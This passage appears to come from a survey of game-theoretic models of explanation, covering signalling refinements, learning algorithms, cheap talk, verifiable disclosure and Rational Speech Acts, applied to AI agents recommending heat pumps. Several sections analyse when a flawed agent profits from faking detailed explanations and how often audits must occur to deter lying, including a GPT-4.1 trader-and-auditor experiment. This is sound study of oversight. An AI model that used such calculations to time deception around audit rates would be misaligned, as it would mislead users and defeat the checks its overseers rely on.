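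The recommendation example shows how D1 differs from the intuitive criterion if detail costs the flawed agent 0.7, with $p=0.4$ and the sound agent's original cost of 0.2 unchanged. In the pooling equilibrium the user declines brief explanations and both types get 0. Either type could now gain from detail if the user were sure to follow, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither, and the user may still distrust detail. But the sound agent gains from detail if the user follows with a probability above 0.2, while the flawed agent gains only if that probability is above 0.7. Under D1 the user therefore attributes detail to a sound agent and follows. The sound agent then gets 0.8 from detail instead of 0, so pooling fails.

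The equilibrium that survives D1 gives the user an expected payoff of 0, the same as under pooling. With a cost of 0.7, a flawed agent would also give detail if users always trusted it, so full separation is impossible. The surviving equilibrium is a hybrid in which the flawed agent gives detail with probability 2/3 and the user follows it with probability 0.7.

In 1990 Cho and Joel Sobel found conditions under which D1 leaves exactly one outcome, a separating one. Zeng uses very similar conditions. Applied to explanations, the conditions are roughly as follows.

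- There are finitely many types, ranked from low to high, and both the explanation and the user's action vary continuously.
- Every type wants a higher action from the user, and the user takes a higher action the better the type they think they face.
- Whenever a lower type would accept a costlier explanation in return for a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to make that trade. This is the single-crossing condition. It gets its name from the curves that show which combinations of cost and response a type finds equally good, since the curves of two different types cross only once.
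- The least explanation is also the cheapest, and the greatest is so costly that no type except perhaps the highest would give it, even to be taken for the best.
- For any fixed belief of the user's, each type has a single best amount of explanation.

In the surviving outcome, every type separates at the lowest cost that still deters imitation. Economists call this the Riley outcome, after John Riley. In Spence's numerical example, able workers buy exactly 1 unit of education, the bottom of the range from 1 to 2 in which separation is possible. With only two types, the intuitive criterion is enough to select this outcome.

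The original recommendation example satisfies single crossing, because giving detail reduces the sound agent's payoff by one unit less than the other type's. It fails the first condition, because it has only two explanations and the user can only follow or decline. Zeng discusses a similar example from Cho and Sobel, in which workers can buy one unit of education or none. That game has a separating, a hybrid and a pooling equilibrium, all of which pass D1. The recommendation example has the same three kinds of equilibrium at $p=0.6$. The theorem is better suited to an agent that can add evidence gradually and a user who can vary how heavily they rely on it. Zeng notes that for games outside this class, the equilibria that pass these tests are hard to characterise and may be numerous.

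### Comparing whole equilibria

The outcome that these criteria select is also odd. With one less able worker in ten, pooling gives everyone 1.9. In the Riley outcome, able workers get 1.5 after paying 0.5 for their unit of education, and less able workers get 1, so both groups are worse off than under pooling. The outcome stays the same if only one worker in a million is less able, but if none were, able workers would buy no education and earn 2.

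Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning behind the criterion. In the example above, the employer concludes that anyone with 0.15 units of education is able. But if all able workers buy 0.15 units, those without education must be less able, and the employer should now pay them only 1. At that wage, a less able worker would also rather buy 0.15 units and pass for able. An employer who foresees this will pay 1.9 to a worker with 0.15 units. That leaves an able worker with 1.825, less than in the pooling equilibrium, so able workers have no reason to deviate from it. The criterion changes one belief and holds the others fixed, though they can't all be true together. Cho and Kreps reported the objection themselves and conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

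This objection does not apply to the recommendation example at $p=0.4$. If sound agents switch to detail, users learn that brief explanations come from flawed agents and decline them, as they already did. A flawed agent still loses by giving detail, so the sound agent does gain 0.8 by switching.

Zeng answers the objection with a criterion called persuasiveness, which compares one complete equilibrium with another. Suppose the players are in an old equilibrium and a new one is possible. At least one type that sends a given explanation in the new equilibrium must be strictly better off there than in the old one. If every other type that sends it there is at least as well off, the new equilibrium is more persuasive. If some of them prefer the old equilibrium, the user imagines the willing types switching first and works out what the old explanations would be worth without them. The new equilibrium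 is still more persuasive if the reluctant types would then switch too, one after another. An equilibrium is most persuasive if it is more persuasive than every other equilibrium that gives the agent's types different payoffs.

A job market with three types of worker shows why the reluctant types might follow. Workers are worth 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. If they all pool without education, each gets 2.1. In another equilibrium, the top two types buy the same amount of education and the lowest buys none, with payoffs of 1, 1.85 and 2.13. The top type slightly prefers this second equilibrium, while the middle type prefers pooling. But once the top workers leave the pool, the wage without education drops to 1.36, and the middle workers are better off leaving too.

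Zeng proves that, under the conditions listed above, the most persuasive pure-strategy equilibrium outcome is unique for almost every prior. Among these equilibria, it gives the highest type the largest payoff, with ties broken by the payoff of the next type down. In the two-type job market, it is pooling when at most half of the workers are less able and the Riley outcome otherwise.

The theorem doesn't cover the recommendation example, but the definition is easy to check there. At $p=0.4$ the criterion selects the separating equilibrium, because the sound agent gains and the flawed agent loses nothing. At $p=0.6$ it selects pooling, because both types prefer pooling to either alternative. In each case, this is the equilibrium that the sound agent likes best. Zeng argues that because the sender moves first, the receiver should expect the sender to play the equilibrium that gives the sender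 a higher payoff. That is plausible as a prediction, but at $p=0.6$ the user would do better in the separating equilibrium.

Persuasiveness can also select among equilibria in cheap-talk games, where messages do not directly affect payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. The older refinements cannot do this, because any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game is also the outcome of an equilibrium in which the sender uses every message, which leaves no off-path beliefs to restrict. Zeng applies persuasiveness to three small games by Joseph Farrell. In one, each type gets 3 if the receiver identifies it, 2 if the receiver learns nothing and 0 if the receiver mistakes it for the other type. Persuasiveness selects the informative equilibrium. In another, the payoff from being identified is only 1 and the other payoffs are the same, and persuasiveness selects the equilibrium in which messages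 mean nothing. In the third, one type would like to reveal itself but the other would always imitate it, so the uninformative equilibrium is the only one.

The criterion doesn't always select an equilibrium. Two equilibria can each be more persuasive than the other when the sender and receiver want the same thing but have two equally good codes. Three equilibria can also form a cycle, each more persuasive than the next. In examples of both kinds, Zeng suggests that the players may fall back on the *least* persuasive equilibrium, a pooling one, because its messages aren't open to rival interpretations, but it is unclear whether that holds more widely. Persuasiveness also doesn't single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model of costless messages, the standard one in the field.

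### Which equilibria learning reaches

All these criteria assume that the players reason their way to an equilibrium, but they might also reach one by trial and error. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four learning algorithms on signalling games with known equilibria. Each algorithm repeatedly adjusts each side's strategy in the direction that currently raises that side's payoff. Projected gradient ascent and mirror ascent differ mainly in how they keep the probabilities valid. Optimistic mirror ascent adds a step that anticipates the next change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training AI systems, learns from sampled plays of the game, whereas the other three use exact expected payoffs.

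The games had two types, two messages and two actions, and came from seven families. For one game in each family, the researchers ran every algorithm 50 times from starting points near a chosen equilibrium and 50 times from random ones. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of a target equilibrium. The table gives the share of successful runs, first for nearby starts and then for random ones.

| Equilibria in the game | Projected gradient | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
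|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, separating | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One, pooling on the low message | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One, pooling on the high message | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Pooling and separating | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Two separating | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
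| Several pooling | 56% / 82% | 52% / 82% | 48% / 84% | 88% / 98% |
| One, hybrid | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The game with both pooling and separating equilibria closely resembles the recommendation example at $p=0.6$. The better type has the same prior, 0.6, and the costs of the high message, relative to the sender's gain from a good response, are 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 0.2 and 1.2 in the example. Every run reached one of the two pure equilibria, and which one depended on where the run started, not on the algorithm. A population of agents and users could therefore settle on either brief or detailed explanations, depending on where they started.

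The game whose only equilibrium is a hybrid resembles the game without a pure equilibrium even more closely. It is a version of a model by Kreps and Wilson, in which an established firm can fight a newcomer or accommodate it. With probability 0.4 the firm is of a kind that always fights, and otherwise it fights with probability 2/3 to look like that kind. The same numbers apply to the sound agent that always gives detail and the flawed one that imitates it. Only the optimistic method reached the equilibrium, typically after 40 steps from nearby starts and 70 from random ones. The other three algorithms never settled down, and the reason may be a cycle like the one in the recommendation game. If users trust detail there, more flawed agents supply it, users then stop following it, flawed agents stop supplying it, and detail becomes trustworthy again.

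Sahitaj and colleagues then enlarged two of the games to four types, four messages and four actions. All the algorithms still found the separating equilibrium in every run. Again, only the optimistic method found the hybrid equilibrium. It now typically took about 10,000 steps when started near the equilibrium, and it failed in 18% of runs started at random points.

Their theory explains part of this. They call an equilibrium strict if every type has a single best message and the receiver has a single best action after every message. Among equilibria in which every message is in use, they prove that the strict ones are exactly those with a kind of local stability, so mirror ascent that starts close enough to one will converge to it. The separating equilibrium of the original recommendation example is strict, so the theorem applies. At either prior, though, their formula guarantees stability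 in the example only while the probabilities of all the wrong choices add up to less than 0.01. The experiments suggest that the region from which learning succeeds is usually far larger. The theorem doesn't cover pooling equilibria, where some message goes unused.

They also identify a class of games with only one PBE, which they call honest-signalling games. Each type has its own truthful message and prefers it to every other message, however the receiver responds. Once the receiver knows the type, one action is strictly best. The equilibrium is unique because every type sends its truthful message, so the receiver learns the type and takes the best action. In these games, players who keep their regret low, in a suitable sense, converge to the equilibrium on average from any starting point. The original recommendation example isn't in this class, because a sound agent prefers giving a brief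 explanation that is believed to giving a detailed one that is doubted. It would join the class if the developer rewarded the sound agent by more than 1.2 for giving detail, enough to cover the effort and outweigh everything it could gain by being brief. The equilibrium would then be unique because of the reward, and the agent would give detail whether or not its explanation persuaded anyone.

### Repeated explanations to a user who may be hostile

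Kreps and Wilson's existence theorem covers an agent that chooses from a finite list of explanations, so that case needs no separate proof. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models*, needed one because their game runs in continuous time. Their game also reverses the usual roles by giving the private information to the user, who may be honest or malicious. A malicious user collects explanations to extract private information from the model or attack it in another way. The system has to decide how much noise to add to its explanations and when to block the user.

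The state of the game at any moment consists of the relevance of the current explanation, a single number that drifts and fluctuates at random, and the system's probability that the user is honest. Kumari and colleagues look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, one in which the players' choices depend only on this current state. It has two relevance thresholds, which vary with the system's trust in the user. A malicious user imitates an honest one until relevance reaches the first threshold, where an attack becomes worth trying. The system blocks the user when relevance reaches the second, higher threshold.

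The uniqueness theorem concerns the malicious user's threshold, which Kumari and colleagues enclose between two curves, one for the most relevant explanation the system would release at a given level of trust and one for the least relevant. Six equations describe what the user gets at these limits, and the proof reduces them to two for the ratio between the curves. A function built from those two equations is negative at one end of the range and positive at the other, so it equals zero at least once. If it also increases throughout the range, it equals zero only once. The theorem's condition, an inequality involving the payoffs from attacking and from continuing to imitate, ensures that the function increases.

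The proof considers only equilibria of this threshold form, in which the malicious user begins by imitating the honest one, so it doesn't rule out other kinds. The paper defines the system's threshold as increasing with trust but later describes it as non-increasing, so it is unclear whether a trusted user can see more or less before being blocked. Simulations with an image classifier and four common explanation methods produced curves that converge as trust rises, as the theorem requires, but Kumari and colleagues chose the payoffs separately to suit each method. Their game covers how much to reveal to a user who may be dangerous, but not the choice among several explanations for a user who only wants good advice.

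## Explanations that cost nothing, and explanations that can be checked

In the recommendation example, detail is good evidence only because it is harder for a flawed agent to produce. For a fluent language model, that difference in difficulty may be close to zero. What the user can learn then depends on how far the agent's aims differ from the user's and on what the user can check.

### An agent that only wants the user to follow

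If we remove the costs from the example, the agent's explanations become cheap talk. The agent gets 1 if the user follows its recommendation and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it says or whether the recommendation is sound.

If users followed detailed explanations more often than brief ones, both types would give detail, since it costs neither of them anything. So in equilibrium, the user must follow every explanation that agents use equally often. At $p=0.4$ the user's posteriors average 0.4, so at least one explanation leaves the user below one half and unwilling to follow, which means the user follows none of them. At $p=0.6$ at least one explanation leaves the user above one half and willing to follow, so the user follows all of them. The posterior might still move, say to 0.55 after one explanation and 0.7 after another, but never far enough to change the user's choice. The user's payoff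 is 0 at the lower prior and 0.2 at the higher one, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 in the separating equilibrium that the costs made possible.

This result depends on the user having only two options. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller earns the same from either of two goods and the buyer takes at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. If the seller stays silent, the buyer expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming the worse good would sell it just as often. So an assistant that earns the same commission on every heat pump can credibly say which one is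 best, but not whether the user needs one.

If the commissions differ, the agent can sometimes stay believable by making its more profitable advice less reliable. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that a sender whose preferences don't depend on its type gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". Wolitzky illustrates this result with an example that can be adapted to heat pumps. The agent earns 1 on a basic pump and 2 on a premium one, and each is equally likely to be the right one for the house. The user gains 1/3 from the right pump and loses 1 on the wrong one, so they buy a pump only when they are at least three-quarters sure it is the right one.

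If the agent recommended the premium pump only when it was right, the user would always buy it, and the agent would then recommend it to everyone. Suppose instead that the agent also recommends the premium pump in a third of the cases where the basic one is right. A user who hears "premium" is then exactly three-quarters sure that it is right, and can buy it half the time. The agent therefore expects 1 from recommending either pump, and has no reason to change what it says. The user gets 1/9 on average, compared with nothing if the agent were silent.

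Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. The agent is indifferent between its two recommendations, yet it must choose between them in exactly the right proportions, according to a fact about the house that it doesn't care about. Any slight preference for one recommendation would presumably determine its choice instead.

### How a small bias limits what the agent can say

Many advisers do care whether the advice suits the user, but would like the user to go a little further than is best. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of this situation. In its simplest version, the type $t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the user considers all values equally likely. Let $t$ be the size of heat pump that suits the house. The user chooses a size $a$, and the agent would like one that is larger than the ideal by a known bias $b$:

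$$v=-(a-t)^2,\qquad u=-(a-t-b)^2.$$

The agent can't report $t$ exactly in equilibrium. If the user believed exact reports, an agent that knew the right size was $t$ would report $t+b$ and get the size it wanted. The user would then stop believing the reports.

A vaguer report can survive. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the case of two grades, "small" and "large". Let $c$ be the size at which the agent switches from one to the other. A user who hears "small" buys size $c/2$, the middle of the range from 0 to $c$, and a user who hears "large" buys size $(1+c)/2$. When the right size is exactly $c$, the agent must be indifferent between these purchases, or else agents just to one side of $c$ would want to switch grades. Its ideal purchase is then $c+b$, and its loss depends only on the distance from that ideal, so $c+b$ must lie halfway between the two:

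$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac{1+c}2\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac12-2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary between "small" and "large" falls at 0.3. The user buys size 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". The agent at the boundary would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either size. "Small" is the more precise report because it covers less than a third of the range, and it also goes against the agent's bias.

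The same condition at every boundary makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$. For $N$ grades to fit, these extra lengths must add up to less than the whole range:

$$4b\,\big(1+2+\dots+(N-1)\big)=2bN(N-1)<1.$$

An agent can use two grades only if its bias is below 1/4, and three only if its bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. An agent with a bias of 0.1 can therefore use at most two. Even if it wrote a different explanation for every house, the user could learn only "small" or "large" from each one.

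Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model divides the types into ranges like this. (The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof.) The number of ranges is finite because the user's possible purchases must be at least $b$ apart. For the type at the boundary between two neighbouring purchases, the agent's favourite size and the user's both lie between those purchases, and the two favourites are $b$ apart.

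The agent loses from its lack of credibility. With a bias of 0.1 and two grades, the user's average loss is about 0.031, and the agent's is 0.01 higher. If the agent could commit to reporting $t$ exactly, the user would lose nothing and the agent only 0.01. With no information, the user would lose about 0.083 and the agent 0.093. Both sides therefore prefer more grades to fewer, and they disagree only about how large a pump to buy once the facts are known.

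### Why the user can always stop listening

Besides the two-grade equilibrium, a bias of 0.1 also allows one in which the user ignores whatever the agent says and buys size 0.5, and the agent says the same thing about every house. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. The user is right to ignore words that don't vary with the facts, and the agent has no reason to vary them if the user ignores them.

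The user doesn't have to be suspicious of unexpected explanations to sustain this equilibrium. After seeing one, the user can keep the prior and act as they would have anyway, so an agent gains nothing by changing its explanation if that choice doesn't directly affect its payoff. The MIT lecture points out that this fails when messages have costs. If an employer treated applicants without a degree exactly like graduates, applicants would skip college to save the expense. For the same reason, the game in the previous section, where sound agents earned a reward for detail, had no equilibrium with identical explanations.

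Unlike Zeng's persuasiveness criterion, a condition proposed by Chen, Kartik and Sobel picks out the most informative equilibrium in the version above. It requires that an agent with the lowest type would not gain by proving its type. Suppose the agent's house needs the smallest pump, size 0. Under babbling, the user buys size 0.5, but the agent would like 0.1, so it loses 0.16. If it could convince the user of the truth, the user would buy size 0 and the agent would lose only 0.01, so babbling fails the condition. With two grades, the user buys size 0.15 and the agent loses 0.0025, which is less than 0.01, so the equilibrium passes. Wolitzky finds the condition natural because an agent with an upward bias should be able to admit credibly to having the lowest type.

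### Checkable explanations and the meaning of silence

Now suppose the agent can withhold facts but cannot say anything false, because the user can check whatever it says. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that an agent may then have to reveal everything, even if its interests directly oppose the user's.

Suppose heat pumps come in four quality levels, equally likely and worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the user. The agent's payoff equals the value the user expects the pump to have. The agent can prove that the pump meets its true level or any lower one, or it can say nothing.

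1. If every agent were silent, the user would expect a value of 2.5. An agent with a level-4 pump would do better by proving it.
2. Silence then leaves levels 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so an agent with a level-3 pump proves its level too.
3. Silence now leaves levels 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and an agent with a level-2 pump also speaks up.
4. Only agents with level-1 pumps remain silent, and the user knows it.

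Economists call this process unravelling. *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents* (van Rooij and de Jaegher, 2013) describes the user as taking a sceptical posture, assuming the worst that is consistent with whatever the agent proves. The user therefore takes "at least level 2" to mean level 2, so the agent gains nothing by being vague.

The effect of letting an agent prove things about its type depends on what it can prove. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, considers adding proofs to Crawford and Sobel's model. If the agent can prove that its type is no lower than its true value, unravelling from the top reveals every type. If it can prove only that its type is no higher than its true value, no new equilibria appear, because an agent with an upward bias rarely wants to show that its type is low. But such proofs let the lowest type identify itself, so they usually eliminate babbling.

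In the recommendation example, the user can check the detailed explanation if they can rerun the calculation from their own energy bills. Suppose this explanation takes no effort to give, and the figures favour the recommended pump only when the recommendation is sound. A flawed agent can then give only the brief explanation, which leaves out running costs. At $p=0.4$, the brief explanation never convinces the user, so every sound agent shows the calculation, and the user correctly takes its absence as a sign of a flaw. The user gets a payoff of 0.4, the most they could get with perfect information. The earlier equilibrium in which users distrusted detail no longer exists, because a calculation that favours the pump now proves that the recommendation is sound.

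At $p=0.6$, though, silence need not mean a flaw. If no agent shows the calculation, the user follows everyone, so a sound agent gets 1 whether or not it shows the figures. Unravelling requires an agent that always gains when the user's opinion rises. This agent would if the user could rely on its advice by degrees, for instance by buying more or less of their heating equipment from it. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that full disclosure is the only outcome when the agent can prove any true fact and always prefers a higher response, and the user has diminishing returns from raising that response.

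In Frechette's (2017) model, commitment, the sender's power to fix in advance what to say, makes unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so.

### When silence remains ambiguous

Unravelling can stop early if proving quality reduces the agent's payoff enough. In the example with four quality levels, suppose that any proof reduces it by 0.6. If the user expects levels 1 and 2 to stay silent, silence is worth 1.5 to the agent. A level-2 agent would get only 1.4 by proving its quality, so it stays silent, as the user expected. But if the user takes silence to mean level 1, silence is worth only 1, and the level-2 agent proves its quality. Both outcomes are equilibria. On average, agents prefer the one with less disclosure because fewer of them lose the 0.6, while the user prefers the one with more.

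An agent may also have no evidence to show. Suppose that at $p=0.6$ only half of the sound agents have the user's energy bills, and that every agent with favourable figures shows them. Out of 100 recommendations, 30 come with proof. Of the other 70, 30 are sound and 40 are flawed, so the user declines them all and misses 30 good recommendations. If only a quarter of the sound agents have the bills, 85 recommendations come without proof, and 45 of those are sound. The user then follows them all, including the 40 that are flawed. A flawed agent therefore does better the more often sound agents lack evidence.

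A speaker may also be able to show only some of the evidence. van Rooij and de Jaegher describe a puzzle by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which a speaker has seen five coin tosses and wants to persuade a listener that at least three were heads, but can reveal only two of them. A listener who accepts any two heads makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible sequences. One who requires two heads in a row makes a mistake in only 5, because a speaker who has seen only two heads is less likely to have a pair that qualifies. By the same logic, a user might give more weight to an assistant's two latest test results than to two that the assistant picks.

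Finally, unravelling depends on the user drawing the inference. Van Rooij and de Jaegher contrast the sceptic with a naively credulous user, who takes "at least level 2" at face value and expects the average of levels 2, 3 and 4. Facing such users, an agent with a pump of any level proves as much as it can, just as it would with sceptics. Its messages still reveal the level exactly, but the credulous user overestimates level 1 by 1.5, level 2 by 1 and level 3 by 0.5. Van Rooij and de Jaegher consider this a problem for the theory, because standard assumptions imply that manipulation never works, yet in everyday life it seems to.

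### Asking a second agent

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that when a user doubts one agent's silence, consulting another can backfire, even one with the opposite bias. In their model, each of two senders wants to push the user's belief about a yes-or-no question in a known direction. Each sender may have evidence, which it can reveal or hide but not falsify.

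If disclosure is free, each sender reveals what it would have revealed alone, and the user gains a second source. When a sender expects the other to reveal more, it reveals less if disclosing has a cost and more if hiding has a cost.

In one of their numerical examples, the user starts at 50% and wants to minimise the squared error of their probability estimate. An agent has evidence 80% of the time, and that evidence alone would put the probability at 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Showing it reduces the agent's payoff by 0.36. Suppose there is only one agent, it wants a high estimate, and it has the 0.7 evidence. Showing the evidence gives it a payoff of 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34. In the equilibrium that is best for the user, staying silent would leave the user's estimate, and so the agent's payoff, at about 0.31, so the agent shows the evidence.

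Adding an agent with the opposite bias that reveals just as readily gives the first agent a reason to hide its evidence. The first agent believes that the truth is probably "yes", so it expects the other agent's report, or its failure to report anything damaging, to move the user back towards "yes" after a silence. Silence is now worth about 0.38. In the only equilibrium, both agents reveal only conclusive evidence. The user's average loss is 0.19, compared with 0.1864 when consulting one agent alone. This slight increase is surprising, because opposing advocates are supposed to bring out the facts. If the cost is raised to 0.38, the user's loss can return to 0.1864.

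Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that Honda received in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Under such penalties, an additional agent always helps the user, because it provides its own evidence and leads the first agent to disclose more. A regulator who wants better explanations might therefore achieve more by punishing omissions than by encouraging second opinions, at least where explaining takes substantial resources.

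These results assume that the agents' evidence is independent given the truth. Two assistants that have read the same brochure and the same six reviews violate that assumption. Kartik and colleagues prove that when agents have opposite biases, and all those with evidence have the same evidence, each reveals less than it would alone, even when disclosure is free.

### Reasoning that the user can partly check

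Most explanations mix claims the user can check and claims they can't. Wu shows that combining the two can achieve more than either alone. In one example, a firm can hire a worker for finance, hire them for accounting or reject them. Half of all applicants are unskilled, a quarter are analysts and a quarter are accountants. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled but not which skill they have, and hiring someone for the wrong job costs the firm twice what a good match brings. Every applicant would rather work in finance. The firm rejects applicants who only show a degree or only state a preference. But in one equilibrium, skilled applicants do both, and the firm hires some of them for each job. The degree rules out the unskilled, and the stated preference, though it can't be checked, then gives the firm some information about the rest.

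Bańka and Chudziak, whose trader and risk manager appeared in the first section, base their approach on such mixtures. Each explanation is a "reasoning artifact", a set of checkable claims and a short free text. The four possible claims concern the trader's intent, whether the risk is within its limit, whether exposure to price moves is within bounds, and the trader's confidence. The risk manager audits a proposal with probability $q$ and checks up to $B$ of the claims. It rejects proposals that fail. In borderline cases it also rejects those without checkable claims, unless the reported risk is comfortably low. They use the name Explanatory Equilibrium for a regime in which partly checkable reasoning persists even though checking is limited and reasoning has a cost.

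Their central condition says when lying doesn't pay. Let a trader gain $V$ if a bad proposal gets through and lose $L$ if an audit exposes it, and let $d$ be the probability of exposure. If a false rationale costs as much to write as a true one, lying doesn't pay when

$$d\,(V+L)\ge V,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d\ge\frac{V}{V+L}.$$

When the costs differ, a lie that costs more to tell should need less checking to deter it. The condition printed in the paper implies the opposite because the signs of its two cost terms are reversed.

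Bańka and Chudziak tested this by having GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, play both the trader and the manager. Each setting had five runs of 200 proposals, about half of them borderline. Without checkable claims, the manager approved about 9% of the borderline proposals when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. With checkable claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. At an audit rate of $q=0.3$, the combined payoff per borderline proposal rose from 0.13 to 1.61. The next table compares the trader's incentives at that audit rate with the results. Bad approvals are the share of approved proposals that broke the rules.

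| Gain from a bad approval | Loss if exposed | Exposure needed to deter lying | Highest possible exposure | Bad approvals | Borderline proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the audits were too rare to deter a trader that cared only about its payoff, even if every audit had exposed every lie. Bad approvals were still rare. Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits, but their own condition suggests another cause, perhaps the model's habit of reporting accurately or the manager's fixed rules. Two other results also suggest this. With claims, the combined payoff was as high without audits as at any audit rate. When the manager checked only one claim per audit, no audit failed, but bad approvals stayed at 0.6%.

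The gain from adding claims also results partly from the experiment's design. Every borderline proposal complied with the rules, so a manager could have approved them all without making a mistake. The manager rejected silence because it was programmed to, not because it inferred anything about who stays silent. Since no trader gave a rationale in free text alone, the experiment can't separate the value of checkable structure from the value of saying more. Bańka and Chudziak call their proposal a design principle and state that it is neither a classical PBE nor a new theorem.

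The recommendation example shows what a PBE with partial checking could look like. Suppose $p=0.4$ and giving detail doesn't reduce either type's payoff. Checking a detailed explanation reduces the user's payoff by 0.1 and always exposes a flawed one. A flawed agent gains 1 if the user follows and loses 2 if exposed. Users can't always trust detail in equilibrium, because every flawed agent would then fake it. They also can't check often enough to stop all faking, because they would then have no reason to check. Instead, the user checks one in three detailed explanations and follows the others unchecked, which makes a flawed agent indifferent between faking detail and being brief. The user is indifferent about checking when one in ten detailed explanations is flawed, which requires flawed agents to fake detail about 7% of the time.

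The user's payoff in this equilibrium is about 0.36, close to the 0.4 possible under perfect information. A user who could commit to checking slightly more than a third of detailed explanations would get nearly 0.39, because no flawed agent would then risk faking one. Bańka and Chudziak's fixed audit rate assumes such a commitment, but a manager would be tempted to break it if all the traders were honest.

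## The cooperative view: say what helps the user decide

Audits and sceptical inferences protect the user from an agent that profits from bad advice. But a colleague who explains a bug usually gains nothing if the listener misunderstands, and on the cooperative view this is the normal case. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, treat a "why?" question as a request for help with something unexpected. In their example of a bad answer, the doorman in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* tells Alice that knocking is useless because he is on the same side of the door as she is. This is true but doesn't help her get inside. A cooperative agent looks for the explanation that most improves the user's understanding or choice.

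The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to help. Someone who hears that Avery ate some of the cookies concludes that Avery didn't eat them all, because a helpful speaker would have said "all" if that were true. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a calculation, the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model.

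### From literal meaning to inference

The calculation has three steps. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) give the standard formulas in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*. The formulas here use the notation of the signalling game.

1. A literal user believes what the explanation states and draws no conclusion from the agent's choice of it:

$$\mu_0(t\mid m)\propto p(t)\ \text{ if } m \text{ is true of } t,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

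2. The agent addresses this literal user. It favours explanations that make the user more confident of the truth, minus the effort $c(m)$ of giving them:

$$\sigma_1(m\mid t)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\log\mu_0(t\mid m)-c(m)]\big).$$

3. A pragmatic user knows that the agent chooses in this way and applies Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_1(t\mid m)\propto p(t)\,\sigma_1(m\mid t).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strictly the agent maximises. The agent nearly always picks the best explanation when $\beta$ is high, and picks almost at random among the true ones when $\beta$ is close to zero.

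A cooperative agent wouldn't recommend the wrong heat pump, so suppose instead that another system has chosen the pump and the agent can only explain the choice. The agent wants what the user wants. The brief explanation, that the pump has the better efficiency rating, is true whether the recommendation is sound or flawed. The detailed one, that the figures for this house favour the pump, is true only if the recommendation is sound. Let $p=0.6$ and $\beta=1$, and ignore effort for now.

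A literal user gives the recommendation a 0.6 probability of being sound after a brief explanation and 1 after a detailed one. With $\beta=1$, an agent explaining a sound recommendation chooses between brevity and detail in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so it gives detail with probability 0.625. An agent explaining a flawed one can only be brief. For the pragmatic user, then,

$$\mu_1(\text{sound}\mid\text{brief})=\frac{0.6\times0.375}{0.6\times0.375+0.4}=0.36.$$

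The user therefore declines after a brief explanation and follows after a detailed one. This holds for every value of $\beta$ because the posterior after a brief explanation never rises above 0.43. Including an effort of 0.2 for detail raises that posterior only from 0.36 to 0.39.

### Why there is only one answer

At the same prior, the strategic game had three equilibria. RSA gives a single answer because literal meanings and the prior determine what the first user believes, each later step has exactly one result, and the modeller decides in advance how many steps to take. The user also needs no off-path beliefs, because the agent maximises only approximately and so gives every true explanation some of the time.

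To interpret an explanation, the user must know why the agent gave it, which depends on how the agent expected the user to interpret it. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a blog post, points out that this reasoning would never end without a starting point. A PBE deals with the regress by requiring only that the two sides' strategies and beliefs be consistent with each other, and several combinations may meet that requirement.

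RSA modellers usually stop after one or two rounds. In the example, further rounds would lower the posterior after a brief explanation from 0.36 to 0.28 and then 0.25, and it would eventually settle at 0.2. More rounds don't always improve communication. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that each round raises a weighted sum of how useful the speaker's words are and how randomly they are chosen, so usefulness itself can fall. They also compared RSA with data from an experiment in which people had to work out which of several figures a word such as "glasses" referred to. The model fitted best after one round, with a correlation of 0.98, and the fit got worse with more rounds.

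### Explaining for the sake of a decision

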